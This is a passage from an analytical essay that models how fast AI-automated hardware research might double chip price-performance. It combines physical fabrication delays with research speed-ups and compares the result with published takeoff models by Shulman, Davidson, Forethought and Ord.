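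Wang gives another reason for scepticism. A fab's many machines depend on one another, so speeding up one may not speed up the whole line. Wang cites an industry analysis that linked AI to 3 to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses, far less than the improvement Forethought has in mind. But that analysis covers today's AI, and Wang's range of 0 to 9% for fabrication is an assumption about the next few years, so neither is evidence about what millions of expert AI researchers could do.

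Cost is another obstacle to building new factories quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* says that building a factory now takes one to two years, and that building one in weeks would need a 50-fold speed-up, with "very large cost penalties". If a company has to recover the cost of a factory in one year instead of the usual ten, the yearly cost rises tenfold. Forethought also notes that people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year when they really tried. Wei's figure of two to three years for a fab suggests that chip factories are harder to rush than most.

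### Low, central and high values

| | L | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 years | A new design on an existing process, with existing packaging and memory. The first version works, and volume wafers start at tape-out. |
| Central | 1 year | A new design that follows Rubin's path, with samples first and volume production afterwards. |
| High | 3 years | A doubling that needs new lithography machines in an existing or nearly finished fab. |

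The low value, 24 to 36 weeks, is the sum of the mask, fab, packaging and testing times for a single trip. It requires AI verification good enough for a company to risk its volume wafers on an untested chip. Few companies would take that risk today, with first-silicon success at 5%, but they might if AI systems had checked the design far more thoroughly than human engineers can.

The central value does not account for AI shortening the physical steps or for a serious fault in the first version. Shorter steps would lower L, and a serious fault would raise it, by about half a year if it required a full repeat. The high value of 33 months is the sum of the 18 months needed to build an EUV machine and the 15 months TSMC needs between completing a building and volume production. It excludes building a new fab because better chips can use existing ones.

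All three values assume that one generation of chips delivers the whole doubling. If it takes two, the total delay could double. Designers could start the second generation before the first returns from the fab, but they would then have to work without its test results.

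## Combining the numbers into an estimate

Chips that people designed earlier keep arriving while the first AI designs are still in the fab, and those chips provide part of the doubling. Adding the physical delay to the thinking time therefore overstates the wait.

### The formula

Suppose AI systems take over hardware research on a particular day. Their first results reach buyers L years later. Until then, price-performance improves at the old rate of one doubling every B years, so by time L the industry has completed L/B of a doubling. After that, progress runs s times as fast, and the remaining 1 − L/B of a doubling takes (1 − L/B) × B/s years. The time from the takeover to the first doubling, T, is therefore

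T = L + (B − L)/s

If AI adds nothing, s is 1 and T equals B. If AI researchers are unlimited and nothing holds them back, T falls to L. The formula works only when L is shorter than B. Otherwise, earlier human research finishes the doubling by itself, and T equals B however many AI researchers there are.

This simple model was made for this estimate and has no published source. It assumes that AI takes over hardware research all at once, that s then stays constant, and that every AI result takes the same time to reach the market. It also assumes that sellers' margins and the cost of making a chip stay fixed.

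Another assumption is that enough human research is in progress to keep the old trend going for L years. That seems safe, because chip firms develop overlapping generations. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the second generation of its chip was "deep in development" before the company deployed the first.

T is measured from the chips on sale on the day of the takeover, whereas the earlier definition of a doubling started from the best design that had passed tape-out. In the formula, human research still contributes L/B of a doubling, whether the next launch is a week or a year away. If we count from that design instead, the whole doubling has to come from research done after the takeover, so T becomes L + B/s, compared with L + B without AI. Either baseline works as long as the no-AI figure uses the same one.

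### Three worked cases

All three cases use the baseline of 1.7 years, or 20.4 months.

In the fastest case, L is 0.5 and s is 7, the speed-up from a 50-fold workforce with a λ of 0.5. Human research delivers 0.5/1.7, or 29%, of the doubling before the first AI-designed chip appears. The rest would have taken people 1.2 years, and at seven times the speed it takes 0.17 years:

T = 0.5 + 1.2/7 ≈ 0.67 years, or about 8 months

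With the same speed-up and a physical delay of one year, which is roughly how long NVIDIA's Rubin took, human research delivers 59% of the doubling:

T = 1 + 0.7/7 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months

For the slowest case, suppose that the first version of the chip has a serious fault, which adds half a year, and that the 50-fold workforce speeds up research only threefold:

T = 1.5 + 0.2/3 ≈ 1.57 years, or about 19 months

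Here AI contributes only the last 12% of the doubling and brings it forward by less than two months.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but progress reaches buyers only when new chips are released. In the 13-month case, the chip that completes the doubling has to tape out about five weeks after AI systems take over hardware research. They could hardly design a chip from scratch in that time, so they would have to finish and improve a design that people were already working on, doing in five weeks what would have taken those people more than eight months.

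OpenAI's Jalapeño gives a rough check on a whole project. OpenAI counts nine months to tape-out, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Their dates put the tape-out in about autumn 2025. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, so the physical delay is around 14 months and the whole project takes about 30. If the team had worked seven times as fast, the first 16 months would have shrunk to 10 weeks and the project to a little over 16 months. Working 70 times as fast would have saved only another nine weeks.

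### Using the estimated ranges

A speed-up of 7 is higher than the central estimate. The central workforce of 750,000 AI worker-equivalents gives an s of 2.4, and with an L of one year

T = 1 + 0.7/2.4 ≈ 1.29 years, or 15.5 months

That is about five months sooner than without the AI systems. The table shows T in months for other combinations, with B at 1.7 years.

| Physical delay | s = 1.3 | s = 2.4 | s = 4.8 | s = 7 | s = 15 | Unlimited s |
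|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 years | 17.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| L = 1 year | 18.5 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| L = 1.5 years | 19.8 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| L = 3 years | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

The first column shows roughly the most AI could achieve with its late-2026 abilities, when people still had to do about three quarters of the research. The s of 4.8 comes from a 50-fold workforce at the central λ, and the s of 15 is for a case where simulation replaces most physical experiments.

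There is some outside support for a central s in the low single digits. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports guesses from people interviewed for a report on chip design. They thought an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as humans might raise FLOP per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. Against the recent trend of 1.5 times a year, that implies an s between 1 and 3.4. They also thought a "perfect" GPU design might be 10 to 100 times better, which implies an s between 2.8 and 5.6 if it took two years. Forethought's own figures are higher, at 2 to 4 and 4 to 14, so it must have used a slower trend or counted these gains on top of the usual ones.

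### Which input matters most

The table below starts from the central case of 15.5 months and changes one input at a time. R has no row because it is the product of H and B.

| Input | Range, best to worst | T in months | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical delay, L | 0.5 to 3 years | 12.0 to 20.4 | 8.4 |
| AI worker-equivalents, N | 7 million to 90,000 | 13.5 to 18.5 | 5.0 |
| Baseline doubling time, B | 1.4 to 2.3 years | 14.0 to 18.5 | 4.5 |
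| Parallelisation penalty, λ | 0.7 to 0.2 | 13.9 to 17.6 | 3.7 |
| Human workforce, H | 40,000 to 250,000 | 14.5 to 16.9 | 2.4 |

L has the largest effect, and it still would if its upper limit were 1.5 years instead of 3. N varies 78-fold in this table and moves the answer by only five months. (The favourable end is slightly too favourable. Seven million AI workers would make the workforce 71 times its present size, where a single exponent overstates the gain. Amdahl's law with a fifth of the work unautomated gives an s of 4.7 and 13.8 months.)

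Under this formula, physical delay matters more as research speeds up. One more month of delay adds 1 − 1/s months to T, or about 18 days at an s of 2.4 and 26 days at an s of 7. Further increases in speed also save less and less time. With L at one year, raising s from 7 to 14 brings the doubling forward by 18 days and, at a λ of 0.4, takes 5.7 times the workforce. Cutting three weeks from the physical delay would save the same amount of time. A company with a very large AI workforce would therefore do better to use it for verification, which can prevent a second fabrication run, than to keep adding designers.

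This holds mainly for the first doubling. If designers start each generation before the previous one returns from the fab, the full delay doesn't repeat. At a constant s, the second doubling follows the first after B/s, which is 8.5 months at an s of 2.4 and about three months at an s of 7. Three months is probably too short for a real product line, since customers need time to test and install each generation. Still, faster research has more effect on later doublings than on the first.

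### Cases slower than the recent trend

The 1.7-year baseline may lengthen, because designers can't repeat the step to 4-bit arithmetic many times and TSMC projects less than half a doubling from its A14 process. But Forethought estimates that chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, or between six and seven doublings. If progress slows, the likely reason is that the remaining gains are harder to reach, for instance because they need new manufacturing processes, rather than that chips are close to a physical limit.

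Suppose that B has risen to 3 years, that the doubling needs a new process with an L of 2 years, and that AI triples the speed of research:

T = 2 + 1/3 ≈ 2.3 years

The first doubling would take 28 months, nearly eight months longer than the recent trend. AI would still have helped, because the doubling would otherwise have taken 36 months. If an existing process is good enough and L is one year, T is 1 + 2/3 years, or 20 months, so a threefold speed-up would only restore the present pace. People could easily mistake that result for evidence that AI had made no difference.

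Rising costs can also lengthen the first doubling. If each chip costs p times as much to make and the seller keeps the same margin, its speed has to rise 2p-fold to double FLOP per dollar. That takes 1 + log₂ p doublings' worth of research, so

T = L + [(1 + log₂ p) × B − L]/s

In the earlier example, where the cost of parts for a $100 chip rose from $30 to $40, p is 1.33 and the chip needs 1.42 doublings. This lengthens the central case from 15.5 to 19 months.

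Actual prices have risen more than that. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for workstations and servers, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000. If higher costs caused the whole rise and it applied to AI chips generally, p would be 1.87. The first doubling would then take about 16 months at an s of 7, or 23 months at an s of 2.4, which is longer than it would take with no AI and no price rise. But some of the increase is surely profit, which the definition of a doubling leaves out.

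NVIDIA's data centre chips also face cost pressure, though much less, judging by its margins. The company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71 and 72% as Rubin shipments grow, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Its costs would rise from about 25 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. To keep its old margin, NVIDIA would have to charge about 13% more, which would offset less than a fifth of a doubling in price-performance. Some of the cost increase is probably temporary, as is usual early in a new product's life.

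Companies that rent their chips face a steeper rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rental increases since January 2026 of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. At the new B200 rate, a dollar rents less than half the computation it did in January, so chip research would have to more than double price-performance just to offset the increase. The price of AI output fell over part of the same period. According to Observer, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. A forecast based on rents would therefore show price-performance falling, while one based on token prices would show it more than doubling in half a year, but neither would measure the effect of chip research.

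The shortage could well last longer than the first doubling takes. In Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, the chief executive of the memory maker Micron expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. When the shortage ends, prices may fall quickly, which could double price-performance for buyers with little contribution from research.

### When automation is gradual

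AI will probably take over hardware research gradually. In a 2025 note on suddenness, Forethought suggests that the transition could take anything from months to decades, and expects it to be slower for chip technology than for software. The transition has arguably begun, as OpenAI says that AI helped to optimise Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing performance into the chip.

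With gradual automation, s becomes a function of time. If s(τ) is the research speed-up at time τ after automation starts, then buyers at time t see the results of research done at t − L. The first doubling is complete when

L + ∫ s(τ) dτ = B, with the integral running from 0 to T − L

Suppose s rises steadily from 1 to 7 over two years, with L at one year and B at 1.7 years. If u is T − L, the condition becomes u + 1.5u² = 0.7. Then u is 0.43 years and T is 17 months, four months longer than if the AI workforce had arrived all at once. The research that completes the doubling happens while s is still below 2.3, so the later rise to 7 makes little difference.

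The doubling takes only 4.5 months if you start counting at the end of the transition, because by then the fabs are already working on designs that AI helped to make. The chips that go on sale on the first day are based on research done a year earlier, when s was 4, and later chips are based on even faster research. The 4.5 months comes from solving the condition, which is now 4u + 1.5u² = 1.7.

| Final s | Sudden takeover | Counted from the start of a two-year transition | Counted from its end |
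|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 15.5 months | 19.0 months | 10.2 months |
| 7 | 13.2 months | 17.1 months | 4.5 months |

L is therefore a lower limit only for a sudden takeover. Two people could agree about every input, yet one could predict a first doubling within half a year of full automation and the other nearly a year and a half, because they start counting at different moments. The shorter estimate applies to a period when progress is already fast, after a transition in which price-performance has doubled about twice.

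### Common errors

Most mistaken estimates can be recognised from the answer. Using R / N alone usually gives a doubling time shorter than the time a wafer spends in the fab. With the central values, it gives 170,000/750,000 of a year, or 2.7 months, while the full formula gives 15.5 months. When the AI workforce is small, R / N instead gives a time that is too long, exceeding B.

Counting production staff as researchers is a harder mistake to notice because the answer still looks reasonable. Adding the rest of TSMC's and ASML's employees to the central H raises it from 100,000 to about 220,000. R / N then more than doubles, to six months. In the full formula, the AI workforce becomes smaller relative to H, which lowers s to 1.8 and lengthens T by only about a month. The best check is to multiply H by the cost of a researcher. At $250,000 each, 220,000 people would cost $55 billion a year,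 far more than the $33 billion research budget attributed to AI chips.

Mishandling improvements already in development can make AI's effect look too small or too large. One error is to leave them out, calculating L + B/s, and then compare the result with B. In the central case L + B/s is 20.5 months, slightly longer than the 20.4 months the industry needs without AI, so the AI workforce appears to slow progress. The result should instead be compared with L + B, which is 32 months. The opposite error is to credit AI with chips that people designed. After a sudden takeover, any doubling that arrives sooner than L must have come from human research or a change in prices.

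People also confuse the price-performance of a new chip with that of the chips already installed. Even in its record first quarter, Rubin made up less than a fifth of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion data centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. If a chip with that share offered twice the price-performance of everything else NVIDIA sold, the average dollar would have bought only 19% more computation, about a quarter of a doubling.

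If purchases and stock lag as they did with Blackwell, a central T of 15.5 months means that price-performance doubles after about 18 months for the average chip purchased and about 27 months for the average chip installed. These figures assume that data centres are ready for the chips, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Forecasters who ignore these lags usually do so in the second doubling, when they double the number of AI researchers on the day the better chip goes on sale, months before most of the computers that would run them exist.

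## Comparing the result with published models

Most published models of AI-driven hardware research address whether progress would keep speeding up, not how long the first doubling would take. But they contain the inputs needed to estimate that time: a baseline doubling time, a research speed-up and sometimes a physical delay. With L set to one year throughout, the formula for T gives a first doubling time of 12 to 32 months from those inputs, compared with 15.5 months in the central case above.

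### Shulman's input-output curves

In his interview with Patel, Shulman based his argument on what he called input-output curves, comparing the growth of research labour with the growth of its results. He set the 18-fold rise in labour found by Bloom and colleagues against a million-fold gain in computing per dollar. The comparison is approximate because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip. Shulman said that if the new computers had run AI researchers, there would have been a million times as many of them, which would have made the 18-fold rise trivial.

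Shulman expected a first doubling that takes "however many months", followed by shorter ones. On his numbers, each doubling needs about 15% more labour than the last, but the labour supply has doubled by then, so it takes 58% as long. If the first doubling took 13 months, the next two would take 7.5 and 4.3 months, and all the later ones would finish within 31 months of the start. He added the condition that computing must be able to supply whatever research needs, because any other necessary input eventually becomes a bottleneck.

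Shulman came closest to estimating the first doubling when he imagined the equivalent of a million people doing the work of NVIDIA's 10,000 or more. He thought they would "pretty quickly" find the design gains available on TSMC's existing processes. If research ran a hundred times as fast, with the two-year doubling time he gave for hardware, T would be 12 months, nearly all of it physical delay. With the parallelisation exponent of 0.4 used above, a hundredfold workforce speeds up research only 6.3 times, and T rises by less than two months. Shulman's much larger workforce therefore changes the first doubling very little, though it matters far more for later doublings.

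### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated the years in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of people's cognitive work to all of it. His Full Takeoff Model tracks software, hardware and the world economy together. Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors framework simply extended the past trend in FLOP per dollar, with a doubling every 2.5 years until hardware reached a limit.

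Davidson instead tied hardware progress to research spending, with each doubling of cumulative spending producing about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Doubling FLOP per dollar once therefore needs 15% more cumulative spending, which was growing about 5% a year, so a doubling took roughly three years. Davidson expected governments and companies to "wake up" to AI's value and raise annual spending by 17% a year. In the long run this would shorten the doubling time to 0.8 years, but slowly, because decades of past spending make up most of the total. Growth in cumulative spending passes 10% only after about eight years, so the first doubling after the "wake up" still takes about three years.

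Davidson thought this forecast felt a little slow, and it was. Price-performance rose about 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings, between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while the forecast implied about one doubling. Some of the difference comes from counting 4-bit arithmetic.

Unlike faster growth in spending, a sudden AI workforce multiplies each year's research at once. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could make hardware research about 100 times as fast. Three years of research would then take 11 days. Davidson's model also has a parallelisation penalty. According to the *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, the model raises research output to an exponent before adding it to the cumulative total. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase would count as tenfold, and the three years of research would take 3.6 months.

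The time to the first doubling barely depends on whether the ceiling on the speed-up is 100 or the 12.6 in the worked case for scarce equipment. If equipment's share stays at 43%, σ has to rise from 0.75 to about 0.85 to produce a ceiling of 100. With a 50-fold workforce, that raises the speed-up from 5.0 to 6.6 and brings the doubling forward by 12 days.

Davidson's model also includes a one-year delay between hardware research and new chips, averaged over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. Even after the delay, factories need months or years to make enough new chips to be a significant share of the world's total.

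Automation is typically gradual in Davidson's model. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of research tasks would speed research up by a factor of 1.2 to 2. The median simulation took 4.3 years to go from that point to full automation of software and hardware research, with an 80% range of 1.6 to 14.6 years. People and AI systems would probably produce at least one doubling of price-performance together during that time.

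### Research in several fields at once

In 2026, Davidson and colleagues modelled research as a network of fields. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, some of which can work on improving chips. Better chips can run more AI researchers working on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

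Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the condition as a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage rise in one field's research output when another field's technology improves by 1%, and growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds 1. With only two fields, and with AI labour able to replace human labour at σ = 1, this reduces to

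f₁ × r₁ + f₂ × r₂ > 1

where f is the share of each field's research that AI does and r is its returns to research. As an illustration, suppose that AI does all software research at an r of 0.8, which is too low for software to accelerate on its own. If AI also does 5% of hardware research at an r of 5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, and progress accelerates. High returns in hardware mean that even a small AI share there can tip the balance.

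Davidson and colleagues ran a similar simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth in the model became infinite, which is called a singularity, within six years. The first hardware doubling would still take almost as long as it does today, because AI that does 5% of the work makes research only 1.05 to 1.2 times as fast. The 5% may be too cautious, since the central estimate above was that AI can already do about a quarter of hardware research, although companies may use it for much less.

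| Model | Baseline doubling time | Research speed-up | First doubling, with L at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, with no AI feedback | 2.5 years | 1 | 30 months |
| Davidson, AI does 20% of research tasks | 3 years | 1.2 to 2 | 24 to 32 months |
| Davidson, unlimited AI workers | 3 years | 100 | 12 months |
| Shulman, a million AI chip designers | 2 years | 100 | 12 months |
| Davidson and colleagues, AI does 5% of hardware research | 1.7 years (assumed here) | 1.05 to 1.2 | 19 to 20 months |
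| Central estimate above | 1.7 years | 2.4 | 15.5 months |

Both models that start with an enormous AI workforce give about a year for the first doubling, because with that much labor only the physical delay is left. The worked estimate is longer because it assumes a smaller workforce and makes a larger allowance for duplicated work and scarce equipment. The other models give even longer times, either because AI does only a small part of the research or because the baseline is longer.

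### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought estimates probabilities rather than speeds. It gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating on its own, compared with 50% for software, 80% for chip production, and 75% for software and chip technology together. These estimates assume full automation and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The main evidence for the 65% is that chip technology has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. Forethought expects this ratio to be lower when only thinking counts as an input, and to fall further as chips approach physical limits, but thinks it probably stays above one.

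It also describes three scenarios, which imply quite different times for the first doubling. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology can sustain acceleration, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the time lags. The first doubling would then take about as long as a doubling takes now. Progress becomes extremely fast only later, once robots are building factories.

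In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, after which growth is slower and driven by hardware. If the thousandfold gain all went into running more AI workers, the central estimate of the AI workforce would grow from 750,000 to 750 million worker-equivalents. The first hardware doubling would still shorten only from 15.5 months to 13 or 14, because the share of unautomated work and the supply of equipment would limit progress.

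In the rapid scenario, software progress comes early enough for AI to shorten the physical delays first. Something like this would have to happen for the first doubling to come well under a year after AI systems suddenly take over hardware research.

### When the second doubling is faster than the first

The published models mostly disagree about what happens after the first doubling. What happens then depends on the returns to AI labour and the physical delay.

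In the growth equation used earlier to derive r, with a parallelisation penalty added, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to

S^λ × A^(−β)

If AI systems do the research and the budget is fixed, the workforce S rises in proportion to price-performance A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The historical estimates of 3 to 5 for r already include the parallelisation penalty, so multiplying them by λ would count it twice.

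Those estimates cover all research inputs, but cheaper chips add only cognitive labour. The relevant number is therefore r multiplied by labour's share of any further gain in research output. That share shrinks as the workforce grows in the worked example with scarce equipment, where equipment takes 43% of spending and σ is 0.75.

| Workforce compared with today's | Labour's share of further gains | r for AI labour, if overall r is 3 | If overall r is 5 |
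|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 8.5 times | 39% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 26% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 500 times | 14% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A larger AI workforce makes the first doubling faster but makes the second less likely to be faster than the first. With 500 times today's workforce, research is so short of equipment that another doubling of AI workers adds little. Companies would presumably buy more equipment, which would raise these numbers, but an 18-month wait for a lithography machine limits how quickly they could do so. The figure in the table's second row is a little too high, because people still make up about an eighth of that workforce and their number doesn't grow. On these figures, 65% looks reasonable for a modest AI workforce and optimistic for a huge one.

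This extension of the central case to a second round assumes that each round of research waits for the chips from the previous one, since more AI workers can run only once computation is cheaper. Without a head start from work people had already done, the first round takes 20.5 months, with 8.5 months of thinking and 12 of physical delay. The new chips double the AI workforce to 1.5 million, which brings the total workforce to 16 times today's and the speed-up to 3.0. At an overall r of 3, the next doubling needs 26% more labour, which lengthens the thinking by about 10%. The second round therefore takes 19.4 months, including 7.4 months of thinking.

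The second round is only a month faster than the first, and a third would take about 18 months. If AI also cut the physical delay by a quarter each time, the second and third rounds would take 16.4 and 13 months. If r were only 0.8, thinking time would rise to 9.5 months, and the second round would be slower than the first even though AI was still doing most of the work.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses delays in general terms and calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. The early argument's series of ever-shorter doublings ends in infinite progress only because each trip takes half as long as the one before. Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, which would rule out infinite progress however much each trip achieves. Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds, for an AI system rewriting the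 software around it, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography.

Progress can still accelerate despite a fixed delay, because a round can deliver more than one doubling. If every round took a year and raised price-performance fourfold, the average doubling time would be six months. Firms can also overlap their rounds, as NVIDIA does, so that new chips arrive more often than once per delay. But the engineers designing the next generation can't use the extra AI workers that the unfinished one before it will make possible.

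*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration, and rising difficulty can later end it. In the same model, a group of organisations can sustain acceleration by sharing improvements even if none of them could alone. That fits the chip industry, where no company controls AI models, chip design and manufacturing together.

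Delays could also grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between starting a project and using it. In its example, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its past growth continued, but only around 2035 with longer lead times. This delay comes mostly after a chip goes on sale, so it would not change T, but it would slow the step from better chips to more AI researchers.

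Nobody seems to have measured the current strength of the loop for chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it for AI software. They calculated that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point, although they see evidence that it is rising. Chip research has slower feedback and less automation, so its present figure is probably further below its threshold.

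### How close chips are to physical limits

Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that there is little improvement left to find in new manufacturing processes or lower-precision number formats, and that if chips are near their limits, more researchers will only reach those limits sooner.

Forethought's estimates leave room for far more than one doubling. It expects a hundredfold improvement within the current paradigm. If chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, the total improvement would be about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. These are rough judgements, and Landauer's limit concerns energy, not cost, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to affect the first doubling.

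Ord's discussion of ceilings helps to show why. A simple way to model a ceiling is logistic growth, in which progress slows in proportion to how much of the available gain industry has used up:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Here K is the highest price-performance possible and k is the growth rate far from the limit. With K at 100 times today's level, the first doubling takes only 1.5% longer than it would without a ceiling, while the sixth takes almost twice as long. If K is just four times today's level, the first doubling takes 58% longer, and the central case rises from 15.5 months to about 20, the industry's current pace without AI. Limits therefore give good reason to doubt a long explosion but little reason to doubt a quick first doubling.

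This model probably understates the risk a little, because one source of gains, such as number formats with fewer bits, can run out suddenly while others continue.

### Inputs that AI cannot supply

A more serious objection is that AI may improve one part of the technology while another part stands still. Cunningham and colleagues describe this for AI software as a "growth spurt". Suppose that two processes each account for half of the cost of a computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Their combined efficiency A follows

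1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can at most double, however good A₂ becomes. If chips worked this way, with AI improving design but not manufacturing, unlimited AI designers would never quite complete even the first doubling.

Gains from design and manufacturing mostly multiply rather than add. A design that gets twice as many operations out of the same silicon doubles FLOP per dollar whatever the wafer costs. Component costs, however, do add. If AI halved the cost of the computing silicon but not of the memory beside it, the whole chip would cost more than half as much as before. The first doubling is therefore likely to come from doing more with the silicon, while later ones may be limited by the cost of components that haven't become cheaper.

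*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related objection, that standard models imply some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. That is implausible, as is the idea that a million mediocre chip designers could outdo an excellent one. Shulman would reply that a company can also use the extra computation to train a stronger model, but this adds a training run to each round and so lengthens the loop. The objection is also weaker if, as this estimate assumes, AI systems already match good human researchers at the start of the period being estimated.

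### Research as a smaller part of growth

Finally, some economists and forecasters doubt that research deserves so much attention, because growth has also come from higher spending. The chip data give this view some support. Measured in doublings, better chips account for about 44% of the yearly growth in computing power sold, and higher spending accounts for the other 56%.

The argument doesn't change T, which concerns only what a dollar buys, but it does affect later doublings. During the 20.5 months of the first round in the worked example, extra spending alone would make the AI workforce about two and a half times as large, while the better chips would only double it. If the second doubling then came sooner than the first, a forecaster might credit AI research with a speedup that came mostly from larger budgets.

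Still, faster research could replace much of the growth in computing power that now comes from spending. With research 2.4 times as fast, price-performance would double every 8.5 months, or grow about 2.7-fold a year, once the first AI-designed chips are on sale. That is slightly more than today's total growth in computing power, so the industry would keep its present pace even if budgets stopped growing at that point. If budgets kept growing, the computing power sold would rise about 4.4-fold a year.
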